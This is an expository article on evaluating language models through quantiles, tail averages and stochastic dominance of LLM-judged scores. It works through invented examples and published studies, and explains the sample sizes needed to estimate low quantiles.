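# Comparing language models by the quantiles of their judged scores

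## What a quantile comparison shows that an average hides

A quantile comparison evaluates language models by the spread of their performance as well as its average. An evaluator collects many answers from each model, scores them, and compares the models at chosen points of their score distributions, such as the score below which the worst 1% of answers fall or the score that only the best 5% exceed. The statistics come from the analysis of experiments, where researchers have long asked whether a treatment helps people at the bottom of a distribution as much as those at the top. A company that offers a public chatbot may worry more about its worst answers than its typical ones, while a mathematician who asks a model for fifty attempts at a proof and needs only one to work cares about the best attempts.

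### From answers to scores

The evaluator starts from a prompt distribution, meaning a stated population of prompts and how often each occurs. The model answers a sample of these prompts, often several times each, because language models usually choose words partly at random and can answer the same question well on one try and badly on the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) drew six answers to every prompt in *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy.

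Human graders are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' answers against a rubric. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the judge receives the question, one answer and the full rubric, and returns a whole number from 0 to 100. Its instructions define 100 as an answer that meets every important requirement with no material error, 50 as one that meets them partially, 25 as one that meets only a small portion, and 0 as one that is fundamentally invalid. Some safety studies score severity instead, where higher is worse, so their scores must be reversed before the same formulas apply.

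A model's score distribution is the spread of scores it receives over a stated set of prompts and repeated answers. Scores vary because some prompts are harder than others and because some attempts at the same prompt turn out better than others. The distribution also depends on the judge. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which tested judges on solutions to research-level mathematics problems, two judges from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family used most of a 1–10 scale, while two from Alibaba's Qwen family gave scores clustered near 10 to the same solutions. The endpoints of the scale matter too. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) had GPT-5-mini score answers between 6.2 and 7.2, and it returned exactly 7.0, equivalent to 80 on a 0–100 scale, in 58.5% of cases. That range is not one anybody would use in practice, but the result suggests that a cluster of scores can come from how the judge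 picks numbers and have little to do with the answers. Two models' distributions are therefore comparable only if the same judge scored both, with the same rubric and scale.

### Quantiles and their differences

Write S for the score of an answer drawn at random from a model's score distribution. The cumulative distribution function gives the share of answers that score at or below any value x:

F(x) = P(S ≤ x)

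The quantile function runs the other way, from a share to a score:

Q(p) = the smallest x for which F(x) ≥ p

Q(0.05), the 5% quantile, is the score that cuts off the worst twentieth of answers, and Q(0.5) is the median. The definition uses "the smallest x" because, in real data, many answers can receive the same score. If a third of all answers receive exactly 80, then F jumps at 80, and 80 is the quantile for a whole range of shares.

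For two models A and B, the quantile difference at share p is

D(p) = Q_B(p) − Q_A(p)

Statisticians call this a quantile treatment effect, where the treatment is a switch from model A to model B. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, point out that a difference between quantiles is in general not the quantile of the individual differences. Model A's 5% quantile may fall on a question about tax and model B's on a question about medication, so D(0.05) compares the bottoms of two distributions and does not measure how much worse B did on any particular prompt. Athey and Imbens argue that only the two separate distributions should matter to a policymaker choosing one treatment for everybody. An evaluator choosing one model for all users is in much the same position.

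We can get the same information by fixing a score x and comparing the share of each model's answers that score at or below it. The difference between these shares, F_B(x) − F_A(x), is the cutpoint difference. It works better than the quantile difference when the scale has only a few grades. Hirata, Byambadalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Distributional Treatment Effects with Partially Observed Outcomes*, give the example of two systems that both have a median rating of 3, although an update has halved the share of answers rated at most 1, from 20% to 10%. The quantile difference at the median is zero, but the cutpoint difference at 1 is ten percentage points.

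### Two models that no single number ranks

Suppose two invented models have normally distributed scores. Model A's scores have mean 70 and standard deviation 5, and model B's have mean 72 and standard deviation 12. A quantile of a normal distribution is its mean plus z standard deviations, where z depends only on p, the share of scores below the quantile. The value of z is −1.645 for 5%, 0 for the median and 1.645 for 95%. So Q_A(p) = 70 + 5z and Q_B(p) = 72 + 12z, and the quantile difference, B minus A, is D(p) = 2 + 7z.

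| Share of answers below | Model A | Model B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58.4 | 44.1 | −14.3 |
| 5% | 61.8 | 52.3 | −9.5 |
| about 39% | 68.6 | 68.6 | 0 |
| 50% | 70.0 | 72.0 | +2.0 |
| 95% | 78.2 | 91.7 | +13.5 |
| 99% | 81.6 | 99.9 | +18.3 |

B leads by 2 points on average. The difference between two means always equals the average of the quantile differences over all shares, so the 2 points are a net figure. The curves cross where 2 + 7z = 0, near the 39th percentile. B's lead above the crossing adds 3.9 points to the average difference, and its shortfall below the crossing subtracts 1.9. A model that was better by 2 points at every quantile would have the same average lead but would be a very different product, because it would have no shortfall at the low quantiles.

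Everyone who prefers higher scores must agree that one model is at least as good overall as another exactly when its score distribution has first-order stochastic dominance over the other's, meaning that its quantile is at least as high at every share. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the classical result that dominance holds if and only if the dominant distribution has at least as high an expected utility under every utility function that never falls as the score rises. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) gives the equivalent result for bounded functions and credits it to a 2007 textbook by Shaked and Shanthikumar. A higher mean is necessary for strict dominance but does not guarantee it.

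If everyone who wants higher scores preferred the same model, that model would have to dominate. The curves of A and B cross, so neither model dominates, and some people who want higher scores must disagree about which is better. Someone who counts any answer scoring 60 or below as a failure would prefer A, which fails 2.3% of the time, to B, which fails 15.9% of the time. Someone who can use only answers scoring above 80 would prefer B, which produces them 25.2% of the time, to A, which produces them 2.3% of the time. We can still rank the models by a single number, such as the roughly 56% chance that a random answer from B beats a random answer from A, but choosing that number means deciding in advance whose preferences count.

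Another weakness of the mean is that it depends on how the scoring scale is spaced. Stretching the lower part of the scale far enough would put A ahead of B on average, even though the answers would stay in the same order. At any given quantile, stretching can change the size of the gap between the two models but not which one is ahead. This is an advantage when the scale is a judge's impression of quality and nobody can say whether the step from 40 to 50 is worth the same as the step from 80 to 90.

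Real scores rarely follow a normal curve. Model B's curve puts about 1% of its answers above 100, which is impossible on a 0–100 scale. Judge scores often cluster at the maximum, with a tail of lower scores, as they do in *XHotpotQA* (2026), where a judge audited 460 short answers from each of two versions of a cross-lingual question set. The mean fell from 95.47 to 94.18 between versions, but the median and lower quartile were 100 in both. The change was in a small tail of low scores, and the standard deviation rose from 14.5 to 19.5. An evaluator who looked only at the quartiles would have learned less than one who looked at the mean, because a quantile comparison shows differences only at the quantiles it includes.

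The evidence on how often real models' quantile curves cross is mixed. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, combined eight automatic metrics on about 5,000 samples and found that the models' quantile curves gave no clear ordering, so they compared tail averages (the mean scores below each quantile) instead. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, had three LLM judges rate the answers of eleven models to 901 socially sensitive prompts. Their score measures harm, so lower is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro on average (0.449 against 0.463) but worse over the most harmful 5% of prompts (3.78 against 3.50). This matches the invented example on a much smaller scale, though Abhishek and colleagues caution that some neighbouring models are statistically indistinguishable in the tail. The other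 nine models rank the same by mean and by tail, so the average gave almost the same order as the tail on these prompts, but an evaluator could not have known this without looking at the tail.

### Where the method comes from

The idea of comparing two samples along their whole length is at least fifty years old. In the simplest model of an experiment, the treatment adds the same amount to everyone's outcome, and the difference between the means then describes the effect completely. Doksum (1974), in *Empirical Probability Plots and Statistical Inference for Nonlinear Models*, considered what to do when no single number turns one distribution into the other. Doksum showed that a function does, and that there is essentially only one:

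Δ(x) = G⁻¹(F(x)) − x

The quantile difference can also be indexed by a score instead of a share. For an outcome x in the first distribution, F, we find the share of outcomes at or below x, look up the outcome at the same share of the second distribution, G, and subtract x from it. For models A and B, this gives Δ(x) = 1.4x − 96, so a score of 60 in A's distribution corresponds to 48 in B's, and a score of 80 corresponds to 96.

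Economists use quantile comparisons to see who gains from a policy. Athey and Imbens apply the method to data on 445 people from an experimental job-training programme in the United States. The programme raised average earnings by about $1,790. The estimated difference was zero at the 10% quantile, where people earned nothing with or without training. It was about $490 at the 25% quantile and $2,340 at the 75% quantile.

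*Large-Scale Online Experimentation with Quantile Metrics* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2019), a paper from LinkedIn, compares two imaginary websites whose pages take half a second to load on average. One loads every page in half a second, while the other loads nine pages in ten instantly and the tenth in five seconds. Users would call the second site slow. Engineers therefore track the 90th percentile of loading time, and LinkedIn extended its A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a page, to cover that percentile as well as averages.

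Evaluators of language models took up these questions later. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied the statistics of experiments to benchmark results. In the same year, Nitsure and colleagues found that Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard statistic, but close to last in all their other rankings. Interest in the tails has grown with the number of users. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) observes that a model answering billions of queries a day will produce even its rare bad outputs, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing candidate models by tail risk. Kelly and colleagues did not compute quantiles, but they raised a similar concern. The five best models in their test answered 96% to 98% of the easy questions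 correctly on a single try. When a model had to get all sixteen answers right, across four tries at each of four variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Hirata and colleagues combine these lines of work, using an LLM judge to score every answer and human ratings of a subsample to correct the judge.

### What the two ends are supposed to measure

Evaluators usually want a quantile to mean more than a score with a stated share of answers below it. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, tested models with many wordings of the instructions around each question and recorded each wording's accuracy over a whole benchmark. They interpreted the 95% quantile of those accuracies as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as low-end performance for a user without such skill. Abhishek and colleagues describe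 the worst 5% of prompts in their sample as the model's worst-case behaviour.

Such readings assume that a low quantile measures worst-case safety and a high quantile measures best-case capability. Under the first assumption, the model with the higher 1% quantile is less likely to do something terrible. Under the second, the model with the higher 95% or 99% quantile can do more when someone gets the best out of it. If both are true, model A is the safer of the two invented models and model B is the more capable. The arithmetic alone doesn't support either conclusion. The first assumption has to hold for answers too rare to appear in the sample and for users who try to provoke them. The second requires that the answers a judge scores highest are in fact the best ones, and that a user could get them on purpose.

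## Choosing which scores to pool and how to summarise the tail

A 1% quantile can be taken over scores for different prompts, repeated answers to one prompt, or different wordings of one task. Whether it measures anything like worst-case safety depends first on this choice, since a model can look safe under one and unsafe under another. The evaluator then has to summarise the low end of the distribution as a number or a ranking, and every summary leaves out some information.

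### Prompts, repeated answers and wordings

A low quantile over prompts shows how a model does on the requests it handles worst. For someone who sends the same request every day, a quantile over repeated answers to that prompt is more useful. A quantile over different wordings of a prompt shows how much the results depend on phrasing, which matters to anyone who had to pick a single phrasing for a benchmark.

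In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They worded the request in ten ways and drew 100 answers from each model for each wording. An automatic scorer rated the originality of the ideas. Wording explained 36% of the variance in originality, the choice of model 41%, and repeated answers to the same wording 11%. The rest came from wordings that suited some models better than others. For the number of ideas in an answer, wording explained only 4% of the variance and repetition 34%. The percentages won't carry over to other tasks, because this was a single, deliberately open-ended one. But the main source of variation can change with what the evaluator scores, even when the answers are the same.

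A larger budget does not reduce all of this variation equally. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) models a benchmark in two steps: each prompt has its own probability p of a correct answer, and each answer is then right or wrong with that probability. If an evaluator draws k answers to each of n prompts, the variance of the benchmark average is

Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nk)

Drawing more answers per prompt shrinks only the right-hand term. The left-hand term comes from differences between prompts and shrinks only when the evaluator adds more of them.

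### How pooling can hide a failure

Suppose a benchmark has 100 equally common prompts, an acceptable answer scores 80, and a failure scores 10. The model never fails on 99 of the prompts but fails half the time on the last one. The pooled failure rate is 0.5%, which is below 1%, so the pooled 1% quantile is 80 and doesn't reveal the failures. The 1% quantile for the last prompt alone is 10.

A model that fails 0.5% of the time on every prompt has exactly the same pooled distribution, but retrying helps its users more. If everyone who gets a bad answer tries again, both attempts fail for 0.0025% of requests, compared with 0.25% for the model with the single bad prompt, where all the repeated failures come from that prompt. Telling the two models apart takes more than one answer per prompt.

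Angell and colleagues argue that current safety evaluations concentrate on which inputs lead to harmful answers and neglect the randomness of the answers. They therefore estimate a failure probability for each prompt separately. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a version in which human graders score a set of answers to each prompt and then average the worst scores.

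Averaging within each prompt before taking the quantile can hide failures that pooling would reveal. If a model scores 10 on 5% of its responses to every prompt and 80 on the rest, every prompt has a mean score of 76.5. Every quantile of those means is therefore also 76.5, whereas the 5% quantile of the pooled scores is 10.

Per-prompt figures are also noisy when they rest on few answers. If a model is right 90% of the time on every prompt and an evaluator draws five answers to each, about 8% of prompts will show three or fewer correct answers by chance. The 5% quantile of per-prompt accuracy will then be 60%, even though all prompts are equally hard. The evaluator can correct for this by drawing new answers to the prompts that looked worst and judging those prompts only on the new answers. A safe default is to report the pooled quantile together with the distribution of per-prompt failure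 rates.

Published quantiles often mix the two kinds of variation. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) scored responses to 700 harmful prompts with an automatic classifier, kept one harm probability per prompt, and reported seven quantiles of those probabilities, from 10% to 99%. Higher scores mean more harm in that paper, so its 99% quantile corresponds to our 1% quantile. Only about seven prompts lie beyond it, and an extreme value among them could come from a prompt that reliably provokes harmful responses or from a single unusually harmful answer.

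### Estimating quantiles over wordings

Maia Polo and colleagues' method, PromptEval, estimates the quantiles of a model's scores over templates (wordings of the instructions) from a small part of the full grid of templates and questions. With 100 templates and 250 questions, computing the quantiles directly would take 25,000 answers for each model.

It first spreads the budget evenly, sending each new test to the template and the question that have had the fewest so far. It then fits a model from educational testing, in which the chance that template i gets question j right is

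P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

In a school exam, θ would be a student's ability and β the difficulty of a question. Here θ measures how well a template works. In the stronger versions of the method, θ depends on features of the template's text, so that similar templates inform each other's estimates. Each template's score is then part observation and part prediction:

estimated score = λ × (observed accuracy) + (1 − λ) × (average predicted accuracy on untried questions)

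where λ is the share of questions already tried with that template. Sorting the estimated scores gives the quantiles.

The obvious alternative, averaging the answers each template received, can exaggerate the differences between templates when each has few answers. With 200 tests spread over 100 templates, each template gets two. If every template were 60% accurate, 16% of them would get both questions wrong and 36% would get both right, so the estimated 5% and 95% quantiles would be 0% and 100% when both should be 60%.

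Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on three benchmarks for which they had the full grid: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, and BIG-bench Hard and LMentry, two collections of reasoning and language tasks. Even the simplest version beat plain averaging by a wide margin. With 200 tests, about 1% of the grid, the estimated median was accurate. Extreme quantiles were usually hard to estimate and needed more tests. This is a problem because they interpret the 5% and 95% quantiles as the results of a novice and an expert prompt writer. They also prove that the estimates converge on the true quantiles as the number of templates and questions grows, if the fitted model is correct. A template that behaves unlike others with similar text would violate that condition, and such templates may well be at the extremes.

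Within a single MMLU subject, scores from the best and worst templates differed by around ten percentage points for most of the fifteen models. The differences were much smaller when averaged over all subjects, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. No set of templates worked best across models.

Later work has qualified these results. *Prompt Stability Matters* (2025) points out that PromptEval does not measure whether a prompt gives stable results when run repeatedly on the same input. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) reused the MMLU data to separate variation across wordings from variation across questions, and reported each model's rank as an interval instead of a single position.

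The high quantiles are also in doubt. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked wording often changes when the evaluation conditions change, especially on small budgets. If 100 wordings were all truly 70% accurate, and each were tested on its own 100 questions, the best would score about 81% on average by chance alone. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this gap the winner's curse. It proposes freezing a shortlist of wordings after the search, then repeatedly splitting a fresh pool of questions, using one part to weight the wordings and the other to score the result. In its tests on eleven open-weight models, the winner's own score could be inflated enough to change the conclusion about whether tuning the prompt had helped. PromptEval's 95% quantile includes some of this luck because the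 method treats accuracy on the benchmark's own questions as the truth.

Part of the sensitivity to wording may come from the scoring rather than the models. A rigid scorer can mark a correct answer wrong because a new wording led the model to format it differently. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that using an LLM judge instead greatly reduced the variation across paraphrases. For two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the standard deviation was at most 1.8 percentage points with the judge. But the wording of the judge's own instructions can also affect the results. When Maia Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 versions of its judging instructions, the ranking of four similar models changed in 36% of them.

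### Summaries of the low end

Once the evaluator has settled which scores to pool, there are several ways to summarise their low end. Write T(p) for the tail average, the mean of the worst share p of answers:

T(p) = (1/p) ∫₀ᵖ Q(t) dt

| Summary | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile | Q(p) | How bad the answers below it are |
| Tail average | T(p) | Whether many poor answers or a few terrible ones produced it |
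| Share at or below a fixed score | F(x) | How far below x the failures fall |
| First-order dominance of A over B | Q_A(p) ≥ Q_B(p) for every p | The size of the lead, and any verdict when the curves cross |
| Second-order dominance of A over B | T_A(p) ≥ T_B(p) for every p | The interests of users who would accept bad answers for a chance of an excellent one |

The share of scores below a fixed cutoff is the easiest summary to explain, and it suits cases where failure has a clear definition. However, it depends on where the cutoff is set and ignores how far past it a score falls. *Beyond Average Safety* counts a response as harmful when the classifier's probability exceeds 0.4, a threshold taken from an earlier benchmark, so a response at 0.41 counts the same as one at 0.99.

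The tail average takes account of severity, but stretching the scale can change which model is ahead, which doesn't happen with a quantile. For example, Abhishek and colleagues report the average over each model's worst 5% of prompts on two scales: a harm score between 0 and 1, and a logarithmic version that stretches out the values near 1 but keeps every prompt in the same order. For the same answers, Qwen3-235B did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 0-to-1 scale (0.967 against 0.971, where lower is better) but slightly worse on the logarithmic scale (3.90 against 3.87). These margins are too small to tell which model is better.

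The tail average can also give no more information than the ordinary mean. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that this happens when fewer answers fall short of the maximum score than the tail contains. If 3% of answers score below 100, the worst 5% consist of those answers plus some perfect ones, and T(0.05) equals 100 − 20 × (100 − mean). Two such models with the same mean must have the same tail average. Judges that give most answers full marks make this likely, and a smaller p avoids it only if there are enough answers to estimate the smaller tail. There is also no agreed way to choose p. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning* gives no rule for particular deployments and suggests that future work could calibrate the level from data on people's behaviour or preferences.

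Dominance requires a lead at every p, which avoids having to choose one. First-order dominance implies second-order dominance but not the reverse, so the second-order version can rank more pairs of models. Nitsure and colleagues cite a result by Ogryczak and Ruszczynski that if one model has second-order dominance over another, every risk-averse person who wants higher scores will prefer the dominant model. Risk-averse here means that each extra point is worth no more than the one before. At p = 1 the tail average is the mean, so a model can never dominate one with a higher mean. The invented models A and B therefore remain unranked, because A has the higher tail average at every p up to about 0.84 but B has the higher mean.

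Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean can penalise a model for high scores as well as low ones, though it seems a simpler way to account for risk. For example, a model that scores 50 nine times in ten and 100 the tenth time gets 40 by this calculation, while a model that always scores 50 gets 50, even though the first model never does worse. In real data, Nitsure and colleagues found that the mean minus the standard deviation ranked Llama 2 7B first on one measure of toxicity, while second-order dominance and two other tail-sensitive measures ranked MPT-30B first.

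### Dominance tests on real models

Nitsure and colleagues' main experiment used samples from Mix-Instruct, a dataset of instructions, each with a reference answer and outputs from twelve language models. The eight automatic metrics compared each output with the reference. To combine metrics with different scales, Nitsure and colleagues replaced each value with its percentile among the outputs of all models, then took a weighted geometric mean of the percentiles. This mean penalises a serious weakness on any one metric. With two equally weighted metrics, an output at the 90th percentile on one and the 10th on the other gets 0.3, while an output at the 50th on both gets 0.5.

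Strict dominance is rare in finite data, because one crossing anywhere is enough to rule it out. The tests therefore use a violation ratio, which del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán had proposed for first-order dominance:

violation of "A over B" = ∫ max(Q_B(p) − Q_A(p), 0)² dp / ∫ (Q_B(p) − Q_A(p))² dp

The ratio is 0 if A dominates and 1 if B does. Nitsure and colleagues added a second-order version, which replaces Q(p) with p × T(p). They averaged each model's ratios against the other eleven models and estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, or recomputing the result on 1,000 random resamples of the scores. They then tested every pair of models, correcting for the number of pairs, and ranked the models by their wins.

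This procedure can produce a winner even when neither model dominates. For A and B from the invented example, the first-order violation ratio of "B over A" is about 0.29, and the second-order violation ratio of "A over B" is about 0.09. With only two models, the one with a ratio below one half wins, so B wins at first order and A wins at second order. A reader who saw only one of these results would not know that the curves cross.

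Flan-T5 was the most striking case. It ranked sixth by mean win rate, which measures how often a model beats the others but not by how much. On the combined score, it ranked eleventh by the first-order test and last by the second-order test. The same tests applied to ChatGPT's own comparisons of the outputs put it twelfth and eleventh, which suggests that the automatic metrics alone did not cause its low rank. Its most favourable dominance ranking, which merged first-order results from the eight separate metrics, put it eighth. The case is strong evidence against relying on win rates but weaker evidence for focusing on the tail, since the first-order test, which weighs the whole distribution, had already put Flan-T5 next to last.

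A second experiment measured toxicity. Five models each completed about 10,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic prompts, ten times per prompt, which gave about 200,000 completions per model. Perspective API, an automatic service, rated the completions on six measures such as insults and threats. The worst 1% of a model's completions could be all ten completions of 200 prompts or one completion each from 2,000 prompts, and the pooled tests do not distinguish between these cases.

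The rankings depended on the prompts. When the service rated completions alone, MPT-30B came first on toxic prompts and Llama 2 7B came first on non-toxic ones in the second-order test. When it rated prompt and completion together, two models had ranks on the combined prompts that fell outside the range of their ranks on the separate sets. Falcon-40B came last of five on both the toxic and the non-toxic prompts, but second on the two sets combined. Llama 2 70B came first on the toxic prompts and fourth on the non-toxic ones, but last on the two sets combined.

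True second-order dominance could not produce that reversal on a fixed score. One model dominates another in this sense exactly when it has a smaller area under its cumulative distribution function up to every score. The area for a mixture of prompts is the weighted average of the areas for its parts, so a model that dominated Falcon on both sets would also dominate it on the mixture. Rankings built from violation ratios do not guarantee this, and the percentile step also changes the scores whenever the pool of outputs changes. These rankings are better read as summaries of one pool than as proof that every cautious user should prefer the top-ranked model.

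The twelve models are now outdated, but later work has built on the method. *SEAM* (2024), a benchmark of multi-document tasks, tested dominance between neighbouring models over ten runs with varied instructions and examples. Only some datasets gave a clear order. Ten runs are enough to show sensitivity to the set-up but too few to estimate a 5% quantile.

The combined score ignores how the metrics depend on one another, but a wrong output may be worse if it is also fluent. In *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024) account for this dependence. They say that A dominates B if we can pair A's outputs with B's so that A is at least as good on every metric in every pair. Estimating this directly takes a lot of data, because the error generally shrinks only as n^(−1/d) for n outputs and d metrics. With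 eight metrics, halving the error would take 256 times as many outputs. They therefore smooth the pairing problem, so that halving the error takes only about four times as many outputs, although they are then testing an approximation to dominance.

An ordinary test loses its error guarantee if evaluators check results as they arrive and stop at the first significant one. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) develops tests of first-order and higher-order dominance that stay valid under continuous monitoring. The tests check whether one option has any upside over another, and the paper recommends them for distributions with similar means and for outcomes that have an order but no natural spacing. Both are common with judge scores, although the paper applies the tests to baseball pitchers.

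## Estimating one model's quantile and how many answers it takes

Once an evaluator has decided which scores to pool, estimating a quantile takes little more than sorting them. Working out how far the estimate could be from the truth is harder, especially at the 1% quantile, where few answers are informative. The methods below assume that the scores are independent draws from the model's score distribution, which isn't true when several answers come from the same prompt. They also assume that the evaluator fixed the number of answers in advance, rather than checking the data repeatedly to decide when to stop.

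### Sorting and counting

In increasing order, the n scores are S₍₁₎ ≤ S₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ S₍ₙ₎. Statisticians call S₍ₖ₎, the k-th lowest score, the k-th order statistic. The usual estimate of Q(p) is S₍ₖ₎, where k is np rounded up to a whole number. With 1,000 answers, the estimated 1% quantile is the 10th lowest score and the estimated 5% quantile is the 50th lowest.

Common software interpolates between neighbouring scores instead, but the choice seems to matter little. Lehmann and Paromau (2025) tried both methods in *Beyond Point Estimates*, on small samples of results from repeated training runs of image classifiers and regression models. The average error was at most about 1% of the true value.

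To put an interval around the estimate, we can use an argument that Howard and Ramdas (2021), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, explain with coin flips. Each answer has a 1% chance of scoring at or below the true 1% quantile, like a coin that lands heads one time in a hundred. The number of answers that do so, K, therefore follows a binomial distribution, whatever the shape of the score distribution. We can't observe K, because we don't know the quantile, but we do know which values of K are likely. If K is at least r, the r-th lowest score is at or below the quantile. If K is less than s, the s-th lowest score is above it. So

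P(S₍ᵣ₎ ≤ Q(p) ≤ S₍ₛ₎) = P(r ≤ K ≤ s − 1) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over k from r to s − 1, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The evaluator picks r and s to make the sum at least 95%.

With 1,000 answers and p = 1%, K averages 10 and lies between 5 and 17 with probability 95.7%. The 95% interval for the 1% quantile therefore runs from the 5th to the 18th lowest score. The 5th lowest score is above the true quantile 2.9% of the time, and the 18th lowest is below it 1.4% of the time. Schultzberg and Ankargren (2022) point out in *Resampling-free bootstrap inference for quantiles* that other pairs of scores would also work. An evaluator who wants at most a 2.5% chance of error on each side has to start the interval at the 4th lowest score, which raises the coverage to 97.6%.

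For model B, whose true 1% quantile is 44.1, the 5th and 18th lowest of 1,000 scores would typically be near 41 and 47. For model A, those scores would be near 57 and 59.5. The same 1,000 answers would give B's mean to within about 0.7 points.

The method also shows that some published tail figures are very imprecise. If we treat the 700 prompts in *Beyond Average Safety* as a random sample, the 95% interval for the 99% quantile of harm runs from the 14th most harmful prompt to the 3rd.

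### Why the tail costs precision

In large samples, the sample quantile is approximately normally distributed around the true one, with variance

Var(Q̂(p)) ≈ p(1 − p) / (n f(q)²)

Here Q̂(p) is the estimated quantile, n is the number of answers, q is the true quantile and f(q) is the density of scores at q, meaning the share of answers per point of score near q. The share of sampled answers at or below q varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/n, as any sample proportion does. Dividing an error in this share by the density gives the error in the quantile. For example, if each point of score contains 2% of the answers, an error of 1 percentage point in the share moves the quantile by half a point of score. Because the standard deviation is divided by the density, the variance is divided by the density squared.

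In a sample of 1,000 answers from model B, the number scoring at or below the true median has a standard deviation of about 16, and the number at or below the true 1% quantile has a standard deviation of about 3. The count varies less in the tail, but the scores there are much further apart. One point of score contains about 33 answers at the median and about 2 at the 1% quantile. A one-standard-deviation change in the count therefore shifts the estimated quantile by about half a point at the median and 1.4 points at the 1% quantile.

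The variance of a mean is σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. For normal scores, the density at the quantile is φ(z)/σ, where φ is the standard normal density and z is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the quantile. The quantile therefore needs

p(1 − p) / φ(z)²

times as many answers as the mean for the same precision. This comes to about 1.6 for the median, 4.5 for the 5% quantile and 14 for the 1% quantile. Estimating B's mean to within one point either way, with 95% confidence, takes about 550 answers. Its 5% quantile takes about 2,500 and its 1% quantile about 7,700. Model A's scores are less spread out, so about 1,300 answers are enough for its 1% quantile.

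These multiples can be far too low when the scores are not normal. Suppose 98% of a model's answers score above 50 and the other 2% are spread evenly between 0 and 50. The 1% quantile is 25, but each one-point range around it contains only 0.04% of the answers. With 1,000 answers, the standard error is about 8 points, and the order-statistic interval would typically run from about 12 to 45. A chatbot that is usually fine and occasionally terrible may well have scores like these, and the low tail matters most for such a model.

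Computing an interval from the variance formula requires estimating the density f(q) from the data, which is hardest where the data are sparse. Liu and colleagues used the average density in a narrow window around the sample quantile. With a fixed window, their standard deviation differed from a bootstrap estimate by more than 5% in about 11% of comparisons, and it did worse at the 90th percentile than at the median. Adapting the window's width to the data reduced the share of comparisons with such differences to 2%. These results come from LinkedIn, which had far more data than most evaluators of language models have.

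The normal approximation also fails in the far tail. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji (2016), in *Extremal Quantile Regression*, suggest using it only when np, the expected number of observations below the quantile, is at least 30. For a 1% quantile, this means 3,000 answers. That minimum may be too low for some distributions. In their example of 200 draws from a very heavy-tailed distribution, the approximation was clearly worse than one designed for extremes when np was 40, and about as good when np was 60. Scores between 0 and 100 can't have tails that heavy, so 30 seems a reasonable minimum here. The variance formula is most useful for planning how many answers to collect. Once the scores are in, the order-statistic interval is better because it requires neither a density estimate nor a normal approximation.

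### The smallest useful sample

Any distribution-free lower bound on a quantile has to be one of the observed scores, and the most cautious choice is the lowest. This bound fails only if every answer scores above the true quantile, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For the lowest score to be a 95% lower bound, we need

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

An evaluator needs 299 answers for a 95% chance that at least one scores at or below the true 1% quantile, and 2,995 for the same chance at the 0.1% quantile. With only 100 answers, there is a 37% chance that all score above the true 1% quantile. In that case, an evaluator who reports the lowest of the 100 scores as the 1% quantile will overestimate it and won't be able to tell from the data.

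| Quantile | Answers before the lowest score is a 95% lower bound | Answers before np reaches 30 | Answers needed relative to the mean, for normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 300 | 2.9 times |
| 5% | 59 | 600 | 4.5 times |
| 1% | 299 | 3,000 | 14 times |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30,000 | 88 times |

Lehmann and Paromau give the same minimum of 299 answers for a two-sided 95% interval for the 1% quantile, and 230 for 90% confidence and 459 for 99%. The one-sided and two-sided minimums agree because there is practically no chance that all 299 answers score below the 1% quantile.

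A sample of 299 answers is enough for a bound, but not a precise one. The 95% interval runs from the lowest score to the 11th lowest, typically about 39 to 50 for model B. Its lower end also depends on a single answer, so one mistake by the judge could make it badly wrong. With 473 answers, the evaluator can use the second-lowest score as a 95% lower bound, and with 1,000 answers, the fifth-lowest.

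Less extreme quantiles need far fewer answers. Lehmann and Paromau are mainly interested in repeated training runs, where even 25 results can be expensive, and according to their table, a 95% interval for the lower quartile needs only 11. One of their examples compares how much an image classifier's accuracy varied because of hyperparameter optimisation (an automatic search over training settings) and because of random changes to the training images. The mean accuracies were almost the same, at 0.874 and 0.872, but the intervals for the 10% quantile did not overlap: 0.870 to 0.873 for the first and 0.860 to 0.868 for the second. A 10% quantile that the evaluator can estimate well may be more useful than a 1% quantile estimated from two or three answers.

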